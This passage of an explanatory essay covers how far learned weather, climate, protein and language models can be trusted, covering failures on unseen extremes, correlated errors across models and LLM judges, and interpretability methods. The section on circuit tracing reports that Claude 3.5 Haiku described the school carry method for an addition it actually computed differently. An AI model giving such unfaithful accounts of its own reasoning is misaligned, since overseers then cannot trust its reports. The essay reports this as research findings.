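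The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms. A forecaster relying on their past scores would have had no reason to expect them to miss the most destructive winds.

The reduced training data still included storms from outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, so the networks had been trained on low pressure. This didn't help, probably because those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour. Networks trained without strong tropical cyclones from only one ocean did much better in that ocean than networks trained without them from any ocean. Those trained without the strong western Pacific storms did as well as networks trained on all the data for 3 of the 13 test storms in that region.

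The failure seems to have come more from the missing examples of strong storms than from a lack of physics. Near a cyclone's centre, the forecast winds and pressures violated a basic physical balance about equally whether or not the networks had trained on strong storms. Sun and colleagues expect other learned weather models to have the same weakness, though they tested only this one.

### Emulators in the wrong season

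A climate emulator is a learned model that reproduces all or part of a climate simulation in much less time. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested seven kinds of network that imitate a simulation's small-scale processes, such as clouds and convection. They trained each network on one season in one region and tested it on the other seasons in that region. They trained 336 networks in total, covering four seasons and four regions with three random seeds.

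Summer weather might be harder to predict than winter weather, so the researchers divided the error of a winter-trained network on summer data by the error of a summer-trained network on the same data. If the errors were 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the ratio would be 1.5, meaning that training in the wrong season raised the error by half. The ratio generally rose with the energy distance between the seasons, for every kind of network and in every region.

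This matters for climate change if a change of season is a good stand-in for it. The team tested that with up to 200 simple networks that predicted monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, the networks that performed better after a change of season also performed better when trained on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested on data from 2019 to 2025. This is useful evidence, but the change in climate over those forty years is small compared with some projections for 2100.

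They also fitted a physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers to the sunlight and heat radiation that reach the ground. Its accuracy fell less than any network's when the season changed, but it was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. A system with separate networks for clear and cloudy skies, each given only the relevant inputs, lost less accuracy than the other networks when the season changed, and it was much more accurate than the formula in the season it was trained on. As with relative humidity in the earlier convection experiments, building some physical knowledge into the design helped, even though the networks contained no physical equations.

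### A binding site that no longer binds

Learned models can also fail on an input that closely resembles their training data. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) examines four models, including AlphaFold 3, that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecule correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

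The researchers started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in a pocket on the protein. The researchers replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, either with bulky ones that fill the pocket or with ones very different from the originals in size and polarity. Physics-based simulations estimated a zero chance that ATP would stay bound in either case. The learned models still mostly placed it in or near the pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

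A milder version of the test used glycine, the smallest amino acid, and all four models still predicted ATP in its original position. That prediction isn't clearly wrong, because ATP was bound 42% of the time in the simulations, compared with 61% for the natural protein.

Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 with all three kinds of replacement on 285 combinations of proteins and small molecules. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the share that put the molecule in its natural position fell from 78% to between 42% and 52%. If the model had responded to the physics of binding, the share should have fallen much further, at least for the two more drastic replacements. The confidence score reliably flags some of AlphaFold 3's other mistakes, but it did little to flag these.

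This is probably because most of these models look up related proteins and use them as inputs. Changing a few amino acids hardly affects that search, so the models receive nearly the same information. But AlphaFold 3 did respond somewhat, gradually moving a sugar molecule out of its pocket as the researchers removed its means of forming hydrogen bonds.

A model that does poorly on one test may still be useful for a related purpose. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* recounts that structures predicted by the older AlphaFold 2 were worse than experimental ones for working out how known molecules bind. But when researchers used the predicted structures to search for new molecules, they found about as many, of about the same quality, as they did with experimental structures.

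### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km wide. In the training data of the main learned weather models, that area had never received more than 33 mm in 12 hours. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast and AIFS forecast a peak of more than 50 mm five days ahead. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still forecast over 40 mm. A third learned model, FuXi, got the timing and place right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm.

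The researchers distinguish between forecasting such an event by extrapolation, where the model learns from weaker events in the same place, and by translocation, where it learns from events elsewhere that were at least as strong and worked the same way. They found evidence of translocation but none of extrapolation. The rain in Dubai came from a kind of storm that is common further north, and the training data contained many such storms with as much rain or more. Retraining GraphCast without those storms would have required too much computing, so the researchers relied on further training with altered data and on tracing which regions affected the forecast for Dubai. Their explanation is therefore less certain than the finding about Category 5 cyclones.

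Learned models have also done well on tropical cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 2025 storms that could be scored, Google DeepMind's FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN's advantage was larger around cyclones than over the globe as a whole, but it still underestimated the strongest winds.

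This fits the FourCastNet experiment, because a cyclone's track depends mainly on large-scale winds that aren't rare, while its peak strength may be rare. Learned models can lose their advantage when the track itself is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall from 2020 to 2024, but not on rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

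Learned emulators of the ocean have also had some success with an unfamiliar climate. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026), researchers gave emulators the conditions of about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was different. The emulators reproduced complex temperature changes in the top 1,000 metres of regions such as the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean. But the ocean's average state was only modestly different then, and the researchers expect future warming to be a harder test.

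These results suggest that learned models can work in a new place or under a new combination of familiar conditions if their training data contain comparable events with the same mechanism. They seem to fail more often when an event's strength or mechanism is new. Dubai's rain was unprecedented there, but meteorologists could recognise the kind of storm that caused it. The altered CDK2 looked familiar by the usual measures of similarity, but a chemist could see that ATP would no longer fit. In both cases, the model's record wasn't enough to judge whether the new case resembled the old ones in the ways that mattered. That took knowledge of the target.

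### Tomorrow's weather and the climate of 2050

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that Google DeepMind's cyclone model has run live since June 2025. The model built up a track record within two Atlantic seasons, and forecasters can keep such a record up to date. If the climate changes slowly, next month's conditions will be nearly the same as last month's, so a growing error will show up before it becomes very large, unless it affects only events too rare to appear in the recent record.

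Nobody can build a record of successes for projections of the next hundred years, because checking each one takes a century. If a model made one such projection and it turned out to be right, the number of successes n would be 1, and solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p would give 0.95. At 95% confidence, a single success therefore rules out only error rates above 95%.

To get more out of existing observations, Watson-Parris and colleagues reserve everything observed after 2015 for testing and forbid developers of learned models to train on it. Climate modellers developed the current generation of simulations with data from before 2015, and nearly a third of all warming so far has happened since. In an idealised calculation, adding the years 2015 to 2025 halved the variance of the estimate of warming by 2050, which reduces its standard deviation by about 30%. Almost all of that information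 was in one number, the amount of warming since 2014. A model can match one number by luck, so the team uses it to reject models that are clearly wrong rather than to rank the rest.

Climate researchers also test models on three past climates, the oldest from 127,000 years ago. For learned models, they add a test they can repeat many times, in which a network trains on the historical period of a simulated world and then predicts that world's future, which the simulation has already computed. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) warns that such a future isn't really new if developers used it while building the model. If they hadn't used it, passing the test for several simulations would show that the network can extrapolate to the futures those simulations produce, but not that the simulations represent clouds correctly.

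Shipway and colleagues think learned climate models will probably need to train on simulations of future climates as well as on past weather. The training data would then cover a warmer world, but the network would also learn any errors caused by the simulations' tuned cloud parameters.

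## When agreement between models counts as evidence

Scientists can't yet check a climate projection for 2100 against observations, but they can check whether several models agree on it. If a dozen simulations with different grids and cloud schemes all show the Arctic warming faster than the tropics, that result probably doesn't depend on any particular grid or cloud scheme. Philosophers call this robustness reasoning. The biologist Richard Levins defended it in 1966 with the slogan "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every model makes some false assumptions, but if these differ from model to model, a result the models share is unlikely to come from them.

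The argument works only if the models' errors are sufficiently independent. Suppose two models each accept 20% of the false claims we show them. If their errors are independent, both accept only 4% of the false claims. If the second model is a copy of the first, both accept 20%, and their agreement adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that also covers the cases in between:

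both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. If each model has an error rate of 20% and the correlation is 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims, more than twice as many as independent models would.

Agreement between correlated models is still some evidence. If each model accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, one model's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.5 (90/20). Acceptance by two independent models multiplies them by about 20 (81/4). If the two models' acceptances have a correlation of 0.36, both among true claims and among false ones, the factor falls to about 8.6.

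### Ten models that count as one and a half

When models predict a number, such as a temperature, scientists often average them. Suppose n models have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of models has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The average of ten models with a correlation of 0.6 has 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 times the variance of a single model. Averaging n independent models reduces the variance to 1/n, so the ten correlated models are equivalent to 1/0.64, or about 1.6, independent ones. Adding more models barely helps, because even a million would be equivalent to only 1.67. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 would make the original ten equivalent to 2.7.

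The formula describes errors that vary from case to case. If every model makes the same error every time, averaging doesn't reduce it. In *TaiJi*, Wang, Li and Wang (2026) compared three learned and two physics-based forecasts of the tropical cyclones of 2020. All five moved the storms too slowly, lagging by an average of 73 to 120 km after four days. For Typhoon Hagupit, some forecasts were early and others late, so the average missed the landfall point by only 14 km. For Typhoon Bavi, all five passed to the west, and the average missed by 51 km. Wang and colleagues trained a network on past storms to correct such shared errors, which reduced the miss for Bavi to 37 km. They needed observations to do this because the agreement among the forecasts didn't reveal the error.

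### Family trees of climate models

Climate scientists learned to be careful about counting models because many of their simulations are related. *ClimateSet* (2023) gives the example of ACCESS-CM2, an Australian climate model that uses the same atmospheric model as Britain's HadGEM3. Others are newer or finer-grid versions of one another. Some models also have a single run while one has up to 97, so counting every run equally would give that model up to 97 times the weight of a model with one run.

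Researchers can detect many of these relationships between models from the output alone, according to *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017). They have drawn a family tree of climate models. *Multi-model ensembles for ecosystem prediction* (2017) mentions an analysis that allowed for this ancestry and found that the error common to all the models was the main source of uncertainty.

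Models that share no code can still share an assumption. For example, the 1979 observations that contradicted a common assumption about convection counted against every model that used it, no matter how many of those models agreed.

### What learned models have in common

Most learned weather models train on the same reanalysis, ERA5. Many also minimise squared error, so they tend to blur storms in the same way. Language models train on overlapping text, mostly use the same basic network design, and first learn to predict the next piece of text. Developers also use existing models to label or write training examples for new ones, which can pass on the existing models' mistakes.

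Retraining a network with a new random seed is a weak test of its answer, because the data, design and loss function stay the same. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that networks with different starting weights often develop features that do the same job. If the retrained networks agree, their answer probably doesn't depend on the random start, but it may still depend on a gap in the data. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on data without any strong tropical cyclones. If all five predicted that an intense storm would weaken, their agreement would not be evidence that the storm would weaken.

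Asking one model the same question repeatedly tests even less, because the weights don't change either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which students put each question to a model 50 times. On difficult science questions with four options, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but about as accurate.

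### The same wrong answers

Different language models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

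Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two people independently choose among three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they will choose the same one 54% of the time. Some of the models' agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. The cause makes no difference to someone who relies on the agreement, because the answer is wrong either way.

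Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that accurate models wouldn't score highly on just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The simplest version of the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

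If the two models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each option. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of this pattern, and preliminary results suggested that even Mamba, an unusual network design, may not make errors much more diverse.

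This matters because developers often use one language model to grade another. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family graded 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

Using a panel of models helps less than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the variance formula, this makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent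 models with the same error rates. Rewording the question or making the sampling more random hardly changed the result. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent votes on these tasks, assuming people are interchangeable.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. For example, three models might answer four questions, with all three getting the first wrong and a different one getting each of the others wrong. Each model is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. But all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, when independence would give an eighth. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on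 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the number predicted from the correlations between pairs.

Choosing models from different families may not make their agreement much stronger evidence. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to label claims true or false from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims labeled true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates affected this share at least as much as the correlation did.

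### Converging on reality or on the data

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more optimistic explanation for why good models resemble each other, which is that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and tends to give similar lists to things it treats as similar. A network trained on photographs might represent a wolf as closer to a dog than to a bus, and so might one trained only on text. The paper reports that as vision and language models get larger, they agree more closely about which things are similar. If the proposed explanation is correct, agreement between good models would be a sign that they are right, because models can be wrong in many different ways and would be less likely to agree if they were.

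Some of the similarity may be an artefact of measurement, because large networks can score as similar by chance. Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by comparing the scores with those for shuffled data, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts. After the correction, overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size, but larger models still agreed more about which items are nearest neighbours. Two models might both place a dog among the things closest to a wolf, but place a bus at different distances from it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the overall trend, so the wider convergence remains an open question.

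Even if the models do converge, they may be converging on their data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. Two weather networks that learned ERA5 perfectly would agree even on its inaccurate vertical winds.

The optimistic explanation and the studies of shared errors can both be right. Suppose the error rates of two models fall from 30% to 5%, while the share of errors they have in common rises from half to nine tenths. Both are then wrong on 4.5% of questions instead of 15%, so their agreement is more reliable. But comparing them now reveals only a tenth of each model's mistakes, down from half.

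To tell whether models agree because they are right or because they share an error, we need cases where the two explanations would lead to different results. The most direct test is to collect questions with known answers and count how often the models are wrong when they agree, as Kohli did. This helps only if future questions resemble the test questions.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They gave models pairs of claims such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", exactly one of which is true. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check can't distinguish two models that accept only the false claim from two that accept only the true one.

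Researchers can test a suspected cause of agreement by removing it, for example by retraining one model without a suspect source of data and checking whether it still gives the same answer. They can also compare models with something that has a different origin. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses recordings of brain activity, on the reasoning that larger language models should match the brain more closely if the convergence hypothesis is correct. Brains don't learn from web text, but people wrote that text, so a human misconception could appear in both brains and models.

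### Two kinds of forecast for one storm

Agreement between a physics-based forecast and a learned one is usually stronger evidence than agreement between two neural networks, because physics-based and learned models tend to fail in different ways. For example, a simulation may represent clouds poorly, while a network may blur its forecasts. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) cites a case in which the physics-based IFS and the learned Pangu-Weather had opposite biases in forecasting strong winds near the ground, so combining them reduced the error. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, combined 31 physics-based runs with 31 learned ones, and the 62 together outperformed either half (NOAA, 2025).

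Disagreement between conventional and learned models can also be useful. In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would move towards southeastern Louisiana (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Google DeepMind's learned model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore as a Category 2 storm. Forecasters with only the conventional models would not have had this warning that the early track might be wrong.

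Simulations and learned models can still make the same mistake. *TCBench* (2026) warns that neither is likely to predict a cyclone's strength well without special adjustments, because the global simulations use coarse grids and the networks train on data that are also coarse. If both forecast a weak storm, that is poor evidence that the storm will be weak. Google DeepMind's cyclone model is an exception.

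Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, measured how much forecasts gain from each other's differences. They used temperature forecasts for weather stations across Britain in the winter of 2024–25. One of their models was a physics-based ensemble from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, which developed it independently of ECMWF's IFS. At two days ahead, the differences between the forecasts reduced the error of a combined forecast by these amounts:

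| Combined models | Reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|
| Met Office simulation and learned AIFS ensemble | about 12% |
| Met Office simulation and IFS | about 11% |
| IFS and learned AIFS ensemble | about 9% |

The two unrelated simulations complemented each other slightly better than the IFS and AIFS did, even though the IFS and AIFS work completely differently. Nkuiate and colleagues point out that AIFS was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF produced with the IFS. The differences are small and come from one country, but they suggest that a network can inherit enough from a simulation through its training data to make agreement between the two less informative.

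The two kinds of forecast often share a starting point too. According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, the learned half of its combined ensemble takes its starting states from the physics-based half. If those states lacked a layer of dry air that the satellites had missed, both halves could forecast too much rain, and forecasters could not detect the error from their agreement.

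## Looking inside learned models as a substitute for theory

Finding out how a model produces its forecast might reveal an error that all the models share, which comparing their forecasts can't do. Climate scientists have long examined simulations this way. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that climate models gained trust partly because scientists could sometimes trace successes and failures to particular components, such as the scheme for clouds. They call this component-level understanding and want researchers to aim for it in learned models too.

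They contrast it with two weaker kinds of understanding. People have instrumental understanding of a model if they know how well it scored on a test. They have statistical understanding if they also know how its output varies with its input, for instance from a saliency map. Different methods of making such maps can give conflicting results. In a 2022 study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, 84% of the practitioners interviewed had run into such conflicts, and many settled them by picking a favourite method.

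### Tracing an error to a component

In 1995 Peter Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry if a group of atmospheric simulations were right. The simulations computed how much heat the sea surface gained or lost at each latitude, but not the ocean currents. If the far southern ocean loses heat to the air every year without getting colder, currents must bring in the same amount from further north. For part of the Southern Hemisphere, the simulations implied that the ocean carried heat north towards the equator instead.

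Gleckler's team suspected the clouds, because the models differed widely in how clouds affected sunlight and heat radiation. Clouds that reflect too little sunlight would let the southern ocean gain too much heat, which currents would then have to carry away. The team replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with observed values and kept the rest of the models' output. When they repeated the calculation, the heat flowed towards the pole, as it should. This replacement traced the error to the clouds, whereas comparing the original result with observations could only have shown that there was an error.

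O'Loughlin and colleagues concede that the components of a climate model interact, so nobody can explain all of its behaviour by examining them one at a time. This is a milder version of Winsberg's worry about testing the parts of a simulation separately.

One of their machine-learning cases concerns the design behind FourCastNet, the model that Sun and colleagues later trained without strong cyclones. Its forecasts became unstable after about ten days and had problems near the poles. The network used a Fourier transform, which describes a map as a sum of waves that repeat in both directions. This treats the map's left and right edges as joined, as they are on a globe. But it also joins the top to the bottom, as if the North Pole were next to the South Pole. In 2023 Boris Bonev and colleagues switched to spherical harmonics, which are waves that fit on a sphere, and the forecasts stayed stable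 for up to a year.

The engineers could find this fault because people had chosen the Fourier transform and knew what it assumed. People had also chosen and understood the relevant part of the model in another case, where Tom Beucler and colleagues trained networks to imitate convection. One network had final layers that enforced conservation of energy and water, and another had no such constraint. The unconstrained network was more accurate in the climate it was trained on, although it typically violated the conservation laws by about 20 watts per square metre. In a climate four degrees warmer, the violations grew to roughly 550 watts per square metre and the constrained network was more accurate. A third network, which was only penalised for violations during training, also did well in the warmer climate, so the improvement didn't require the special layers. Their advantage is that people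 know which part of the network guarantees conservation.

Neither case required anyone to find out what the fitted weights were doing. Most of what GraphCast or AIFS does depends on those weights, so people who want to understand these models component by component have to look for components that no engineer designed.

### Probes, interventions and dictionaries

In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) distinguish functional interpretation, which concerns how a model's output relates to its input, from mechanistic interpretation, which concerns the operations in between. Mechanistic interpretability works mainly with activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes for a given input.

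A probe is a simple formula that estimates some known quantity from the activations. To fit one, researchers need the activations for many inputs, along with the true value of the quantity for each. They usually measure its success by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. A high score on new inputs shows that the activations contain information about the quantity in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. The small "exclusive or" network from earlier has h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. If we add a third unit, h₃ = x₁, and multiply it by zero in the final sum, a probe can read x₁ perfectly from h₃ even though h₃ has no effect on the answer.

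To find out what the network uses, researchers run it on an input, change some of the activations, and see how the output changes. If we set h₂ to zero in our example, the output for two ones goes from 0 to 2, and the outputs for all other inputs stay the same. So h₂ is what makes the network answer 0 when both inputs are 1. Setting h₃ to zero changes none of the outputs. Such interventions support conclusions about causes inside the network, but they can mislead if the altered activations are unlike any that a real input would produce, or if later layers compensate for the change.

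Both methods require researchers to decide in advance what to look for or what to change. In a large network it is hard to know where to start, because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this by breaking the activations into more meaningful pieces. It takes a huge collection of activations without any labels and learns a dictionary of patterns, called features, such that

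activations ≈ constant + a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + …

with only a few of the factors a₁, a₂ and so on different from zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs for which a feature is active and guess what it stands for. The dictionary thus supplies hypotheses, which they still have to test with probes and interventions.

### A network that adds by turning

The best-known complete success is with a small network that learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and then worked out how it computed the answers.

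The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock with 113 hours. For a number a, the angle is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The first layer stores the sine and cosine of this angle. The middle of the network then combines the two inputs with the usual trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

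Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For 100 + 50 and the candidate 37, a + b − c is 113. This corresponds to k full turns, so the cosine is 1, its maximum. Subtracting 113 takes no separate step, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it was.

A single value of k doesn't clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With k = 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 1.4.

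To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the network's output except the five frequencies. Its loss fell by 70%, so the account is enough to explain the network's success, and the rest of the output only added noise. In another test, they removed the ten patterns of activation that carry the sines and cosines for those frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing, so nothing else in the network could do the job. The account comes close to being both what researchers call faithful, meaning that it describes what the network really does, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that matters to the output.

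The explanation also revealed gradual learning that test scores had missed. The network soon memorised all its training examples, but it did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it improved suddenly. By measuring the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had been forming since about pass 1,400.

Yet nobody needed the explanation to trust this network, because a computer can check all 12,769 pairs. The explanation is also specific to one set of weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that other networks learned a different algorithm for the same task, nicknamed "pizza" in contrast to the "clock", and that one network can contain several algorithms in parallel. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would require automated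 methods.

### A hurricane feature in GraphCast

Researchers have only begun to apply these methods to learned weather models, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) points out. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) built a dictionary of 4,096 features for GraphCast, which has 36.7 million weights. They studied the eighth of its 16 layers, which holds 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe. At most 32 of the features are active at any one point.

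Some features follow the time of day, the seasons or bands of tropical rain. Two track the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from other variables, but they stress that they have shown only a correlation.

As a check, a second dictionary was made for a copy of GraphCast with random weights. It also contained features with daily and yearly rhythms, because the network's input weather data have those rhythms. Such a rhythm is therefore poor evidence that the network learned anything in training. But the random network's most active features mainly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's corresponded much better to weather. The trained network also had features that followed the layout of its internal grid and often had nothing to do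 with the weather. Whether these harm the forecasts is unknown, but similar clues led engineers to the Fourier transform.

One feature is active mostly in tropical cyclones. Used as a cyclone detector, it has an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit in the layer. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cyclone points that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

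MacMillan and Ouellette then intervened on this feature during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. Strengthening the feature made the forecast storm stronger, and weakening it made the storm weaker. For moderate changes, the storm kept roughly the same path and died out over land, and its winds remained in balance with its pressure. This is much better evidence that the network uses the feature to forecast storms than a correlation would be. But when they strengthened the feature by 50%, the storm grew without limit, which no real storm could do. They also leave open whether the balance between winds and pressure comes from what the feature represents or from later layers correcting for the intervention.

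Another way to look inside is to turn each layer's activations back into weather maps. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues did this in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) for GraphCast and two models with quite different designs, Aurora and ArchesWeather. For each layer, they fitted a linear conversion that allowed the model's own final stage to decode that layer's activations. In all three models, the early layers mainly adjust large weather patterns and the later ones fill in finer detail. Large-scale winds stay in balance with the pressure through all the layers, while smaller-scale winds come into balance gradually. An engineer investigating blurred forecasts could use such maps to see which layers fail to add detail. The maps don't show what calculation each layer performs.

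Elana Simon and James Zou found similar features in the protein model ESM-2. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where other molecules bind, compared with only 46 individual units per layer.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

A dictionary gives one possible description of a network's activations, and a different description may be just as good. If dictionary features were the network's real components, two dictionaries for the same network should contain the same ones. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, shared only about 30% of their features even though nothing but their random starting points differed. Patrick Leask and colleagues found that features can often be split further. For example, one that stood for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany"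 and "famous person".

Dictionaries have also done poorly in some practical tests. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team that included Neel Nanda reported using probes to detect harmful requests to a language model. On requests unlike those used to fit the probes, the ones based on dictionary features did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on the raw activations. The team made dictionaries a lower priority.

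The instability matters less if researchers only rely on conclusions that every dictionary supports. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, made five dictionaries for the same layer of GraphCast and compared them with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The best cyclone feature's F1 score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the dictionaries. In one dictionary that feature scored far higher than the next, while in another the top two were almost equal. Someone who studied only one dictionary could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether GraphCast has a single cyclone detector.

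But in every dictionary, several features tracked where the cyclones were, and a smaller group also tracked the shape of the pressure field around them. In the second half of the network, the best features matched a cyclone's position six hours ahead more closely than its present position, as expected of a network computing a six-hour forecast. Liu and colleagues made no interventions, so their results show what the features correspond to but not how GraphCast uses them.

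### Following a single answer through a language model

Circuit tracing goes further than a dictionary by recording how features affect one another. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of sparse features, ran it on one prompt, and diagrammed which features influenced which. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". The model answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced those features with the ones for California.

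"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the carry-the-one method taught in school. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning is therefore unreliable evidence of how it computes an answer.

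The researchers obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts. The substitute predicted the same next word as the original model only about half the time, so they had to add corrections for each prompt to make the two agree. Even a good diagram explains only one answer to one prompt, and a slightly different prompt may activate different features. These explanations are much narrower than Nanda and colleagues' account of addition, which covers every possible input.

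### Accurate orbits without gravity

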